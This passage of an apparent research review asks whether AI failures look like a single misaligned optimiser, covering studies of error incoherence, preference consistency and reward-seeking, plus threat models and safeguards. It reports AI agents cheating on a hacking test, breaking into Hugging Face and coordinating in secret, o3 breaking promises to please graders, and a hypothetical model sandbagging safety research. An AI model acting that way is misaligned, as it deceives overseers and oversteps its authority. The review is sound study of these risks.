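Models reason for longer about harder questions, so the link between longer reasoning and incoherence could just mean that models are less consistent on hard questions. To test this, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median length. The longer half had much higher error incoherence, although it was about as accurate. Telling the models to reason for longer did not have this effect, and it made the errors slightly more consistent in every model except Sonnet 4. Extra reasoning therefore does not seem to cause incoherence by itself, but an unusually long attempt may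 be a sign that the model has lost track of the problem.

One critic suggests that the scatter in wrong answers may come from the questions rather than the model, and the comparison does not rule this out. If a question has one wrong option that is tempting at a glance and two that need a long argument to justify, short attempts that go wrong will cluster on the tempting one, while long attempts that go wrong will spread across all three. The correlation between long reasoning and scattered errors holds either way, but it is less clear that long reasoning makes a model erratic.

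Averaging several attempts also made errors more consistent in the paper's experiments, as theory predicts. For example, if bias² is 2 and variance is 8, error incoherence is 80%. Averaging 16 attempts reduces the variance to 0.5 and error incoherence to 20%. This is useful for exam questions, but once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file, it cannot average that action with other attempts.

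### Bigger models

The results on model size are mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors. The remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, where variance shrank more slowly than bias. Hägele and colleagues call this trend on the hardest questions noisy. A critic who reviewed each experiment thought that increasing model size usually improved consistency or left it unchanged. A co-author replied that the answer depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and the team's revised summary describes the relationship as inconsistent.

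In an experiment that bears more directly on goals, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, here a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers infer that the networks learned the correct target sooner than they learned to head for it steadily. This matters because defenders of the baseline fear the opposite order, in which a machine becomes a capable optimiser before it has the right goal.

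But a small network that stops short of the lowest point is not aiming for a different one. As the same critic pointed out, its bias comes from a lack of ability, so we can infer little from it about machines that can reach the target but pursue another. Every network in the experiment was given the right target to copy, so the result is about how skill develops and is only weak evidence about how a machine might acquire a wrong goal.

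Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained it to have. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

### What the ratio leaves out

Critics first objected that error incoherence doesn't measure how large the error is. In the dial example, the nearly perfect model in the bottom row scores 1, the same as the hot mess. A broken machine that gives the same answer to every question scores 0, which counts as perfectly coherent.

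Error incoherence can also rise while a model's bias, its consistent tendency to err in one direction, stays the same. Suppose a model has a bias² of 9 and a variance of 1 on a short task, so its error incoherence is 10%. On a longer task, its bias is the same but it makes more slips, which raise the variance to 27 and error incoherence to 75%.

Rare failures raise a further difficulty. Suppose a model can either keep faith with its users, which counts as 0, or betray them, which counts as 1, and that it betrays them in a share p of its tries. The average squared error is then p, and bias² is p², so

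error incoherence = (p − p²) / p = 1 − p

A model that betrays its users once in a hundred tries has an error incoherence of 99%, whatever its reason. By this measure, a rare betrayal looks like an accident even if the model planned it.

Hägele and colleagues accepted part of the criticism. They agreed that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, that they had not studied other kinds of coherence that matter for alignment, and that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence. They rewrote their online summary to make clear that they measured only the make-up of the errors. In the revised abstract, they call the measure "error-incoherence" and say that the effect of scale depends on the experiment. They still predict that AIs will sometimes cause industrial accidents and are "less likely to exhibit consistent pursuit of a misaligned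 goal".

They also defended that prediction against critics who said that AI companies are working hard to build systems that can carry out long, difficult projects, so coherence in the ordinary sense is bound to increase. One author replied that the companies are trying to reduce total error, and that this doesn't determine whether the remaining errors will be consistent. The same author thought people would be in a much better position if a model's wrong aims differed between copies and changed over time.

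Another defence starts from the fear, shared by many supporters of the baseline, that a machine's abilities will carry over to new situations but its good aims will not. Such a machine would pursue the wrong aims competently and would seldom have reason to act differently on each try, so its errors would be mostly bias. Finding mostly variance is therefore some evidence against the fear. How strong that evidence is depends on whether the tests gave the models a chance to act on wrong aims, and exam questions give them little chance.

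Hägele and colleagues split bias into two parts: the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what its training rewarded and what the developers wanted. These roughly match goal misgeneralisation and goal misspecification. The researchers believe their tasks had almost no misspecification, because the right answers were known, and this limits how far their results apply to the paperclip story. They worry that where training does reward the wrong thing, misspecification would come to cause most of the remaining error as models improve and the other errors shrink.

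In the dial example, if a faulty grader rewarded a setting of 3, a perfect student would choose 3 every time and have an error incoherence of 0. So the results count mainly against Yudkowsky's version of the story, in which training fails to give the AI the intended goal, and do little to weaken the popular version, in which people ask for the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues therefore recommend more work on reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task properly.

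### Models that could not stop

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tests the story more literally, by checking whether language models keep seeking more of something however much they have, as the paperclip maximiser does. It uses four simple games based on biology and economics, in which too much of a thing does harm or each further unit is worth less. Two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, played each game ten times, for 100 steps each time.

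In one game, each model had to keep two quantities near their targets despite random changes. After each step the model saw its reward, which fell if either quantity was too far above or below its target. Both models often did well for a while, then began accumulating one of the quantities. In one run, GPT-4o mini added 15 units at step 31, then 20, then 25. With a few interruptions, it kept adding larger amounts until it added 325 units at step 99, when the quantity was almost 11,000 above its target.

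In another game, the model had ten units to divide between two goods at each step, and both goods had diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 until the end it gave all ten to the same good. A hint about the need for balance improved results considerably but didn't prevent every failure.

These runs look very much like a paperclip maximiser's, but it is doubtful that a goal produced them. A system pursuing reward would have stopped, since its inputs showed the reward getting worse. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have drifted into imitating their own recent actions. A model that has just written 15, 20 and 25 may write 30 because that is how such a sequence continues. They also suggest that training may add objectives together. That would resemble the division of 100 units between paperclips and people, where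 one side received everything because the value per unit was constant.

The study gives examples of failure but no overall rates, and in some runs the models succeeded to the end. Models can also fail in less orderly ways over long runs. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta quote a study by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson in which language models ran a simulated vending machine. Every model had runs that went off course because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered.

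The runaway games also show that error incoherence doesn't measure how consistently a model behaves within a single run. If a model gives all ten units to one good in half of its runs and all ten to the other good in the rest, its average is a perfect five and five, so its bias is zero and its error incoherence is 100%. Yet in each run it pursued one good and ignored the other. Hägele and colleagues said they had not studied this kind of coherence, but a single run by a powerful enough machine might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

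### Preferences that fit together

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models what they would prefer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and made the models choose between two at a time. They also swapped the order of the options, in case a model favoured whichever came first.

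If the models' choices were meaningless, they should often be circular, with a model preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices between each pair of three options would be circular a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. In the largest models the rate was below 1%, and it generally fell as models became more capable.

Mazeika and colleagues then checked whether a single scale of value could account for the choices. They gave each event an average value μ and a spread σ², so that the chance of a model preferring x to y is

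P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ turns a distance on the scale into a probability. If x is worth one unit more than y and each has a spread of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The scales fitted the choices of larger models better. Some of the values were disturbing, and in some cases models put their own existence above human well-being. Mazeika later said that the rates at which models traded some lives for others moved much closer to one for one when the models reasoned before answering. The values may therefore differ between quick answers and considered ones.

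A later preprint, *Incoherent Values?*, tests the same claim more severely. It takes 100 of the events and writes seven versions of each, from worst to best. One set runs from ten minutes of faint contentment to ten minutes of the most intense happiness a person has ever felt. Models put two versions of the same event in the right order 97.3% of the time. The paper then has them choose between each version and a fixed alternative, such as saving one alligator from death. As the versions improve, a model with coherent values should choose them over the alternative at least as often as before, but the models' choices fit this pattern only 59.5% of the time on average. Letting them reason first generally helped.

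Some of the lapses could be chance. Each rung in the alligator example had 20 trials, and a model that chooses an option half the time will often score 11 percentage points too high or too low over that many trials. Chance is a less likely explanation for the large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result, 80.1%, while a GLM-4.5 model trained only to predict text scored 10.1%. A version of the same model with further training scored 79.5%. If that difference is typical, much of the consistency comes from the later training that gives a model a settled character, as Amodei's account of personas would suggest. Size mattered less than Mazeika and colleagues had thought, since the small Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better than GPT-5.4.

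Both studies are about stated preferences. A model can rank 500 events in a perfectly consistent order without ever acting to bring any of them about. A consistent ranking also isn't a sign of one overriding goal, because someone with many ordinary concerns could produce one too. The findings count against the idea that models have no stable values, but a paperclip maximiser would also have to act on its values.

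### Working for the grader

The best evidence that training can produce a consistent wrong aim is about reward-seeking, which means acting to please whatever grades the system instead of doing what its users or developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that reward-seeking is hard to detect, because a reward-seeker and an obedient model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

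The researchers used training to change what a model believes about its grader, because a model given the grader's preferences in its instructions might recognise a test and do whatever it thought the testers wanted. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other set reverses the two preferences. Each copy then faced a situation in which it could complete its task only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor.

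Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

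Less dramatic tests gave a similar result. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the researchers made models believe that graders and other people disagreed about small matters of style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. The models sided with the grader more as training went on. When neither party was a grader, the models' preferences changed much less. The researchers also examined gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model. A version that had learned to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

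The formula for yes-or-no outcomes allows a rough comparison with the hot mess results. If the broken promise counts as a single question, error incoherence is 60% for the early version that believed the grader rewards completion and 13% for the late version. On this question, training made the failure more frequent and more consistent. Hägele and colleagues looked mostly at tasks where doing as well as possible also meant doing what people wanted. Højmark and colleagues tested cases where the two conflict, which are the only cases where a wrong aim can be detected.

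This fits Christiano's warning that training rewards high scores rather than help. It fits the paperclip maximiser less well, because a reward-seeker's aim depends on what it believes about the grader, while a paperclip maximiser would want paperclips whatever it believed about the grader. The late version of o3, for example, became very honest when it believed honesty was rewarded. Højmark and colleagues also expect reward-seeking to vary with the situation, so a model might think hard about graders in a coding task but not in ordinary conversation.

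The danger depends on why the model wants approval, which the method cannot detect. A model that values approval for its own sake may eventually try to seize control of the grading. A model might instead want approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals or gaining influence later. This second model would be close to Bostrom's machine, and it would have no reason to keep pleasing the graders once they had lost their power over it.

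### What OpenAI's agents wanted in July

In July 2026, many OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder reports that OpenAI first said the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. The independent evaluator METR investigated with Redwood Research and published a different explanation in August. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR reconstructed the agents' motive as wanting to find out how the scoring program worked.

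*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, so they no longer needed the solutions. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheating. About 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments had found one another on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many seem to have believed that the scorer would reject a correct answer obtained in the wrong way, and the test's published materials gave them some reason to think so. An estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into as the test intended, so many agents had no honest way to succeed.

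In some respects, this resembles Bostrom's machine that cannot stop checking its 32 paperclips. The agents already had their answers but kept acquiring access and information because they could not be sure of the grade. A small aim, with no penalty for going further, was enough to give them a reason to use other people's computers.

The agents also pursued much the same goal, despite working on separate tasks. That counts against the hope that the wrong aims of different copies would diverge. Hundreds of copies with the same training, facing the same test, had a common interest in understanding the scorer, and they cooperated to do so. But they did not behave like parts of a single optimiser. At least one recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it, and another, which had taken part in the attack, vetoed a plan to deceive people.

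The reconstruction of motives has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, according to the opening of their report (reposted by beSpacific, 2026), and concentrated on a single week in July. They could not question the model behind most of the activity. They relied heavily on another OpenAI model to read the records, and it sometimes described the agents' conduct too favourably. Their investigation did not cover how training had produced such motives.

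The agents do not seem to have sought lasting power. A month before the break-in, METR (2026) had reported that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceive people or overstep their authority to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no case in which agents had taken extreme measures to gain long-term power. The motive METR found in July fits that pattern. A paperclip maximiser would have had reason to keep any access it gained, because that access could help it make more paperclips, but an agent that aims only for a good grade has little use for a stolen password once the test is over.

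This depends on agents having short tasks, and developers are giving them longer ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running work. The model's persistence helped it solve hard, open-ended problems but also gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. OpenAI paused access to the model after failures that it had not anticipated in its existing tests. Hägele and colleagues found that errors become less consistent as tasks get longer. However, an agent can make erratic mistakes and still keep returning to the same objective.

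### A preference hidden among the errors

The agents' conduct in July was easy to notice, but a consistent aim could also go unnoticed among errors that look random. In an invented example, a model completes 20% of a set of hard coding tasks when the instructions present the work as research on making AI more capable, and 12% of the same tasks when they present it as safety research.

In any one of these tasks, the failure would look like random error, because the model leaves most of the items unfinished even when it is trying. A systematic pattern appears only when the results are compared. Some of the apparently random error in a hard task may therefore reflect a consistent preference that nobody has thought to test for.

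The comparison would not show why the model did the work badly. The model might have ethical doubts about the work, like an employee who does a job badly instead of refusing it on principle. That would be closer to Amodei's picture of humanlike characters than to a machine with a worthless goal, because people would recognise the model's reasons.

But a misaligned optimiser with the goal of making safety research fail could produce the same figures, and it might express ethical doubts to hide that goal. Under either explanation, researchers who used such a model to study the safety of its successors could unknowingly get worse results than it was capable of producing.

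## Would protection against a misaligned optimiser cover the other dangers?

Preparing for an AI that pursues one wrong goal could be sensible even if AI systems seldom fail that way. Whether it is depends on spillover, the degree to which work against one scenario also reduces the danger from others. Spillover can be negative, because a safeguard against one danger can make another more likely.

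### Where the published threat models agree

*Clarifying AI X-risk*, by DeepMind's AI safety team (November 2022), reviews the best-known accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe and sorts them by technical cause and by path to catastrophe.

The technical cause can be bad feedback in training, which the team calls specification gaming (roughly, goal misspecification), or goal misgeneralisation, which appears in situations outside the system's training. The team counts feedback as good only if it rewards exactly what a competent, well-motivated AI would have done. By that standard, a single bad score among millions is enough to classify a failure as specification gaming, which the team admits is a drawback.

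One path to catastrophe is misaligned power-seeking, in which a system gains power because doing so helps it reach a goal its designers did not intend. The other is complicated interactions between systems that people depend on heavily and cannot easily stop or replace.

Five of the threat models share a category, which combines technical causes with the power-seeking path. They came from Carlsmith, Christiano (his story about influence-seeking systems), and the AI researchers Ajeya Cotra, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. A threat model consists of a development model of how people come to build the powerful AI and a risk model of how it then causes harm. The five differ more in their development models. The team's companion post, *Threat Model Literature Review*, explains that Carlsmith says little about how the dangerous systems come about. Cotra describes one company training one model, Alex,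 with human feedback on many tasks. Shah treats any kind of training as a huge search through possible programs that keeps whatever scores better. But all five involve a system that plans and has a goal nobody wanted, so a reliable way to prevent that would help in every case.

The team then asked which threat model would most likely explain a catastrophe if misaligned AI caused one. In its consensus development model, companies scale up the deep-learning methods of 2022 and train the resulting models on human feedback, with few fundamental new ideas. In its risk model, both technical causes contribute, misgeneralisation slightly more. Training produces a "misaligned consequentialist", which judges the outcomes of its plans by a measure its designers did not intend. It seeks power and hides its aims, researchers cannot see inside it well enough to notice, and important people do not understand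 the warning signs. Bostrom's machine worked in much the same way, though it got its goal differently. One member of the team has since reaffirmed the consensus model, but is unsure whether language models will become goal-directed enough for that kind of deception.

DeepMind concluded that researchers may agree more than their arguments suggest, although they still disagree about how hard the problem is and what would count as solving it. Some of this agreement comes from what the team chose to review, which was popular accounts in which the main source of risk is technical. It left out accounts in which people make bad decisions about how to use AI. The team had barely analysed interacting systems, and found no threat model that combined them with misgeneralisation. The review is good evidence that protection against one kind of AI takeover would help against others, but the team did not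 examine whether it would also help against a war or a coup.

### Ngo's misaligned coalition

Ngo argues for a wider overlap in his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*. He suggests dropping the distinction between misuse, where people use AI to do harm, and misalignment, where an AI does harm of its own accord. The distinction is clear while AI is a tool. But people will misuse an AI agent mostly by telling it to do something by itself, and everything it does after that could look just like what a misaligned AI would do.

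Ngo points out that misalignment and misuse pose similar technical problems. Monitoring an AI and monitoring its users take much of the same infrastructure. An AI hiding its aims resembles one with a backdoor, a secret trigger that somebody planted in training, because both behave well until some input changes their behaviour completely. An AI sending another AI a hidden message that makes it misbehave is similar to jailbreaking, in which a person finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. Ngo would replace both categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately. He thinks defenders usually do not need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

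Protection against a misaligned optimiser could also help against secret loyalties. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how the head of an AI company could order its AI workers to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, until it reached the army's systems. An auditor who can find a goal that arose by accident has a fair chance of finding one that somebody planted. According to the paper, monitoring, openness about what AI can do, and security against insiders should also help against both coups and AI takeover.

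Shah, whose threat model was one of the five, keeps the distinction between misuse and misalignment that Ngo would drop. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's safety plan and group dangers by the defences they need. Against misuse, they would keep dangerous abilities away from bad actors by vetting users, training models to refuse, and guarding the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Against misalignment, they would improve training and the supervision behind it, then treat the model as an untrusted insider in case the training had failed. Vetting users doesn't stop an AI from misbehaving while it works for an honest user. But both halves of the plan use monitoring and access controls, so Ngo is right about a good part of the work.

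Ngo's example of bioweapons policy shows how far defences against different AI dangers overlap. If the fear is that terrorists will make the weapons, openly releasing powerful AI models looks dangerous. But Ngo thinks armed forces have probably made most of the worst bioweapons, and states will have the AI whether or not anyone releases it. In that case, open release might help by giving defenders the AI too. He concludes that the size of the actor matters more than whether humans or AIs are in charge. If he is right, defences that work against a small coalition may fail, or backfire, against a large one.

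Some dangers involve no coalition. *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of destroying it for a large personal benefit. Companies that hand decisions to AI because their rivals have are not grabbing power illegitimately. Shah and colleagues call such dangers structural risks and leave them out of their plan because each tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution.

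### When the AI does what its owner wants

The philosopher Simon Friederich argues in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies* that solving alignment would create a catastrophic risk of its own. He is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do practically all intellectual work at least as well as people. An AGI that always tries to do what its operators want would give them enormous power. He thinks somebody would almost certainly abuse that power eventually, and that this could cause extinction or a permanent dystopia.

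Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, accept that aligning an AI can make it easier to misuse, but they deny that this follows from the meaning of "aligned". An AI can be aligned with one person, a company or everyone. If it is aligned with everyone who matters morally, it cannot be used against any of them. But alignment techniques work for whoever holds the model. A government could take an AI that serves everyone and retrain it to serve the government. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that the researchers who introduced constitutional AI, in which a model learns from another model's feedback instead of people's, acknowledged that their method also makes it easier to train "pernicious systems". An AI that nobody has aligned is also of little use to an owner who wants to misuse it, because the owner cannot count on it to carry out a long plan.

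This negative spillover can offset much of a safeguard's benefit. Suppose, using invented figures, that better alignment cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 20% to 5% but raises the chance that somebody uses AI to seize power from 2% to 10%. If at most one of these can happen, the total risk falls from 22% to 15%. The work is still worth doing, but the added risk of a human seizing power shrinks its benefit from 15 percentage points to 7.

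One defence against a coup is to build AI that refuses to help with one, whoever gives the order. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that an AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed most of the time. But safety researchers also want AI to be corrigible, which means that people can correct its goals, and anyone who can do that can also change them for the worse. The paperclip maximiser is the classic argument for corrigibility, because it would resist any attempt to change its goal. Someone who fears a coup has reason to want that same resistance, provided the goal is a good one. Developers could ease the conflict by requiring several independent people to approve any change, but an institution would have to enforce that rule, because training the AI can't supply it.

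Some technical work avoids this drawback. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung single out robustness, which makes a system behave reliably on unusual inputs. Robustness makes jailbreaks harder without making the system more obedient. But a perfectly robust system with a bad goal would be hard to redirect.

### Faults that alignment would not cure

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the ways AI could kill all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intends the killing: a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself or nobody. They observe that humanity survives only if it blocks all five paths. This is true by definition and doesn't establish how likely each path is, but it does show that alignment could leave some dangers in place. An aligned AI has no plans of its own to kill people, but it might still break down.

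Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, discuss this possibility in a report on loss of control. They expect commercial and military pressure to put AI in charge of more critical work, with more permissions. Society would eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI has enough ability and access to cause a disaster if anything triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", where a system stops working as intended although nothing is wrong with its goals. Their example is a fault in early GPT models, which explained the word "distribute" when asked about one rare string of letters.

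Stix and colleagues argue that even if researchers solved alignment, every deployment would be "a roll of the dice". They say nobody could show in advance that a system would never malfunction, since people usually discover such faults only when they happen.

How much this matters depends on how likely a disastrous malfunction is. If the chance is 1% each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. If the yearly chance is 0.01%, it is about 0.5%. Stix and colleagues give no such figure, and explaining the wrong word is far from a disaster. Shah and colleagues think severe harm from AI mistakes is much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary testing works well when there is no adversary. *Alignment is not all you need* likewise predicts that malfunctions will mostly go away as AI becomes more competent. Hägele and colleagues, however, expect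 advanced AI to have industrial accidents. But RAND's team thought extinction would take deliberate and sustained effort, which a malfunction does not involve.

The main remedy that Stix and colleagues propose, giving each AI only the access and permissions its task requires, would also work against a misaligned optimiser. If an AI that manages a power grid has no way to disconnect a whole region, it can't do so by mistake or on purpose. A limit that holds against a clever machine trying to escape it should also hold against a broken one that isn't trying. Methods for detecting lies don't carry over in the same way, because they rely on a gap between a model's output and its beliefs, and a model that is sincerely wrong has no such gap.

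### Four survival stories

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) starts from the ways humanity might survive AI, whereas most work on AI catastrophe starts from the ways it might die. The paper first sets out an argument with two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of these premises must be false, and the paper describes two ways each could fail.

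| Survival story | How humanity survives | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough | AI can help to improve AI, and the field has plenty of money and talent |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Whoever carries on while others stop stands to gain a great deal |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has no goal that leads it to destroy people | AIs will work for rival companies and compete with people for resources |
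| Oversight | People detect and disable dangerous AI | Small chances of failure add up |

An AI that cared only about obscure mathematics and left people alone would count as aligned here. But Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this would last, because companies have no use for an indifferent AI and would keep building until they had one they could exploit. Oversight is also harder than it looks because they want humanity to survive for thousands of years, and a failure with a 0.01% chance each year has about an 18% chance of happening within 2,000 years.

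The stories work like slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, and disaster gets through only if the holes line up. So the probability of doom is

P(doom) = (1 − t)(1 − c)(1 − a)(1 − o)

where t, c, a and o are the chances that a technical plateau, a cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, each on the assumption that the ones before it have failed. If every chance is 50%, doom comes to 6.25%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% each it is one in ten thousand. Cappelen and colleagues think the obstacles rule out the most optimistic figures, and that the risk is at least 5%.

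The chance that alignment and oversight both fail depends on whether their failures are linked. Suppose each would work in half of all futures. If they fail independently, both fail in a quarter of futures. If whatever spoils alignment also spoils oversight, both fail in half. Cappelen and colleagues expect some overlap, because AIs in conflict with people would be harder to control.

The slices can also weaken one another. A ban might require a frightening accident, and good oversight prevents accidents. In their example, safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030, so nobody bans anything, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They recommend being ready to push for a ban after an accident, not causing accidents or letting them happen. Alignment and oversight can also conflict. If AIs have goals of their own, people may do better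 to treat them as partners, but oversight means watching them and switching off the ones that misbehave.

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, replied in the same journal that they consider too few mechanisms of catastrophe. She thinks their model suits decisive catastrophes better than accumulative ones. If AI harms society by spreading through banks, armies and governments until they are all fragile, a technical plateau will not prevent catastrophe, because the weaker AI already in use could be enough to cause it. The model's rule that one working slice is sufficient then fails. People also can't count on an accident to warn them. Before the financial crisis, banks that ran short of cash could borrow from other banks, so small failures did not lead to stricter rules, and the whole system grew weaker. She suggests testing whole social systems under stress, as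 central banks now test banks.

In their published reply, Cappelen and colleagues concede that there are other ways to fail. The United States and China might, for example, fight a nuclear war over the race to build AI before either had built anything very powerful. But they say their model covers slow catastrophes, because any AI that could destroy humanity over centuries counts as extremely powerful, so there would have been no plateau. This defends the model by changing the definition of a plateau. Measuring what AI can do would not be enough to tell whether it had reached one, since the answer would also depend on how fragile society had become.

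Leonard Dung made the opposite complaint, that Cappelen and colleagues had left out ways to survive, such as aligned AIs holding misaligned ones in check. They accept this as a fifth story and agree that their method gives an upper limit, though they doubt that it is far too high. The limit covers only the dangers in their model, so the risk of a nuclear war over AI would have to be added. Carlsmith's method instead gives a lower limit. He multiplied the chances of six steps towards a takeover and got 5% by 2070, but a takeover could happen without some of those steps.

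None of the four stories deals with a ruler whose AI obeys him. The layers of protection are meant to stop AI from destroying humanity, and in the ruler's case alignment has worked.

### Which safeguards carry over

The arguments so far give a rough idea of how each kind of safeguard would affect each danger. Interpretability here means research into what goes on inside a model. Limits on misuse include vetting users, blocking dangerous requests and watching for abuse. Security means protecting models from theft and tampering, and restricting what an AI can access.

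| Danger | Alignment training | Interpretability | Limits on misuse | Security | Institutions and law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned optimiser | Helps | Helps | Helps in part: monitoring carries over, vetting users does not | Helps | Helps |
| Malfunction | Does nothing | Helps in part: may expose a fault, but a search for lies will miss it | Does nothing | Helps | Helps |
| Misuse by terrorists | Either way: teaches refusal, but makes a more capable assistant | Either way: can reveal abuse, but anyone holding the weights can use it to alter the model | Helps | Helps | Helps |
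| Seizure of power by insiders | Either way: an AI may refuse illegal orders, or replace the people who would have refused | Either way: can reveal secret loyalties, or help insiders to install them | Either way: can bind insiders, or leave them as the only users | Either way: prevents tampering, but is an excuse for exclusive access | Either way: can divide power or concentrate it |
| War between states | Either way: fewer accidents, but more dependable weapons | Does nothing | Does nothing | Either way: keeps AI from rivals, but secrecy may frighten them | Helps |
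| Gradual disempowerment | Either way: AI serves people better, so they hand over more | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Helps |

The entries for war and gradual disempowerment are the least certain, since they rest on reasoning and not on any study of safeguards.

Almost everything that helps against terrorists can backfire when the danger comes from insiders. Davidson and his co-authors warn that a chief executive or an official could demand sole access to the most capable models for security reasons, and somebody planning a coup would want that same access. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that publishing a model's weights, by contrast, stops a few people from having powerful AI to themselves and helps independent safety researchers, but also gives more people the chance to abuse the model and makes it harder to keep aligned.

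The same two philosophers are more hopeful about institutions. They call a measure a "uniform improvement" if it reduces the risks of both takeover and misuse, and their candidates include slowing the race between companies, requiring outside risk assessments and making developers liable for harm. A survey of 76 experts offers some support. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked them to rate 27 measures against four dangers: disruption of critical services, damage to democracy, biased decisions, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Depending on the danger, 70% to 91% agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective. Among the leading measures, agreement varied least for whistleblower protection, from 66% to 75%. For filtering a model's inputs and outputs,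 a more technical measure, it ranged from 51% to 84%.

These ratings are opinions, not measured effects, and AI takeover was not among the four dangers. Uuk and colleagues also note that the ratings assume the law requires each measure, companies carry it out well, and competent regulators oversee it. That assumption makes the comparison with technical work a little unfair, because alignment training means particular techniques with known defects, whereas "institutions and law" can mean whatever rules would work if people agreed on them. Actual rules can do harm. *AI-enabled coups* ends with a story in which the American government puts all advanced AI development under one authority to protect national security, and the man it appoints uses the AI to overthrow the president.

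## Does planning around one scenario distort priorities?

Some safeguards work against one danger but not against others, so it matters which scenario researchers have in mind when they build them. Critics of the paperclip maximiser can therefore argue that its fame has led people to study one danger and spend too little time on others that deserved more.

Lopsided attention doesn't by itself prove that priorities are distorted. Suppose, with invented figures, that two dangers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that n researchers working on a danger reduce its chance to 10% ÷ (1 + n/10). If all of a field's 100 researchers work on the first danger, its chance falls to 0.9% but the second stays at 10%, for a total of 10.9% if we add the two. An even split leaves about 1.7% for each, or 3.3% in total, so concentrating on one danger is a serious mistake in this case.

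Now suppose that each researcher working on the first danger also does half a researcher's worth of good against the second. Putting everybody on the first danger leaves a total of 2.6%, while an even split leaves 2.8%. The best division is about 85 to 15. A field that spends most of its effort on one of two equally likely dangers may therefore have its priorities right. Critics have to show both that attention is lopsided and that the neglected dangers need work that research on the favourite one doesn't supply.

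### What specialists believed in 2020

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020, most of them at leading organisations in the field, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how probable it was that each of five scenarios was responsible: a single hostile superintelligence that quickly becomes able to dominate the world, Christiano's two stories, a war that AI had made worse, and deliberate misuse. There was also an option for "other scenarios".

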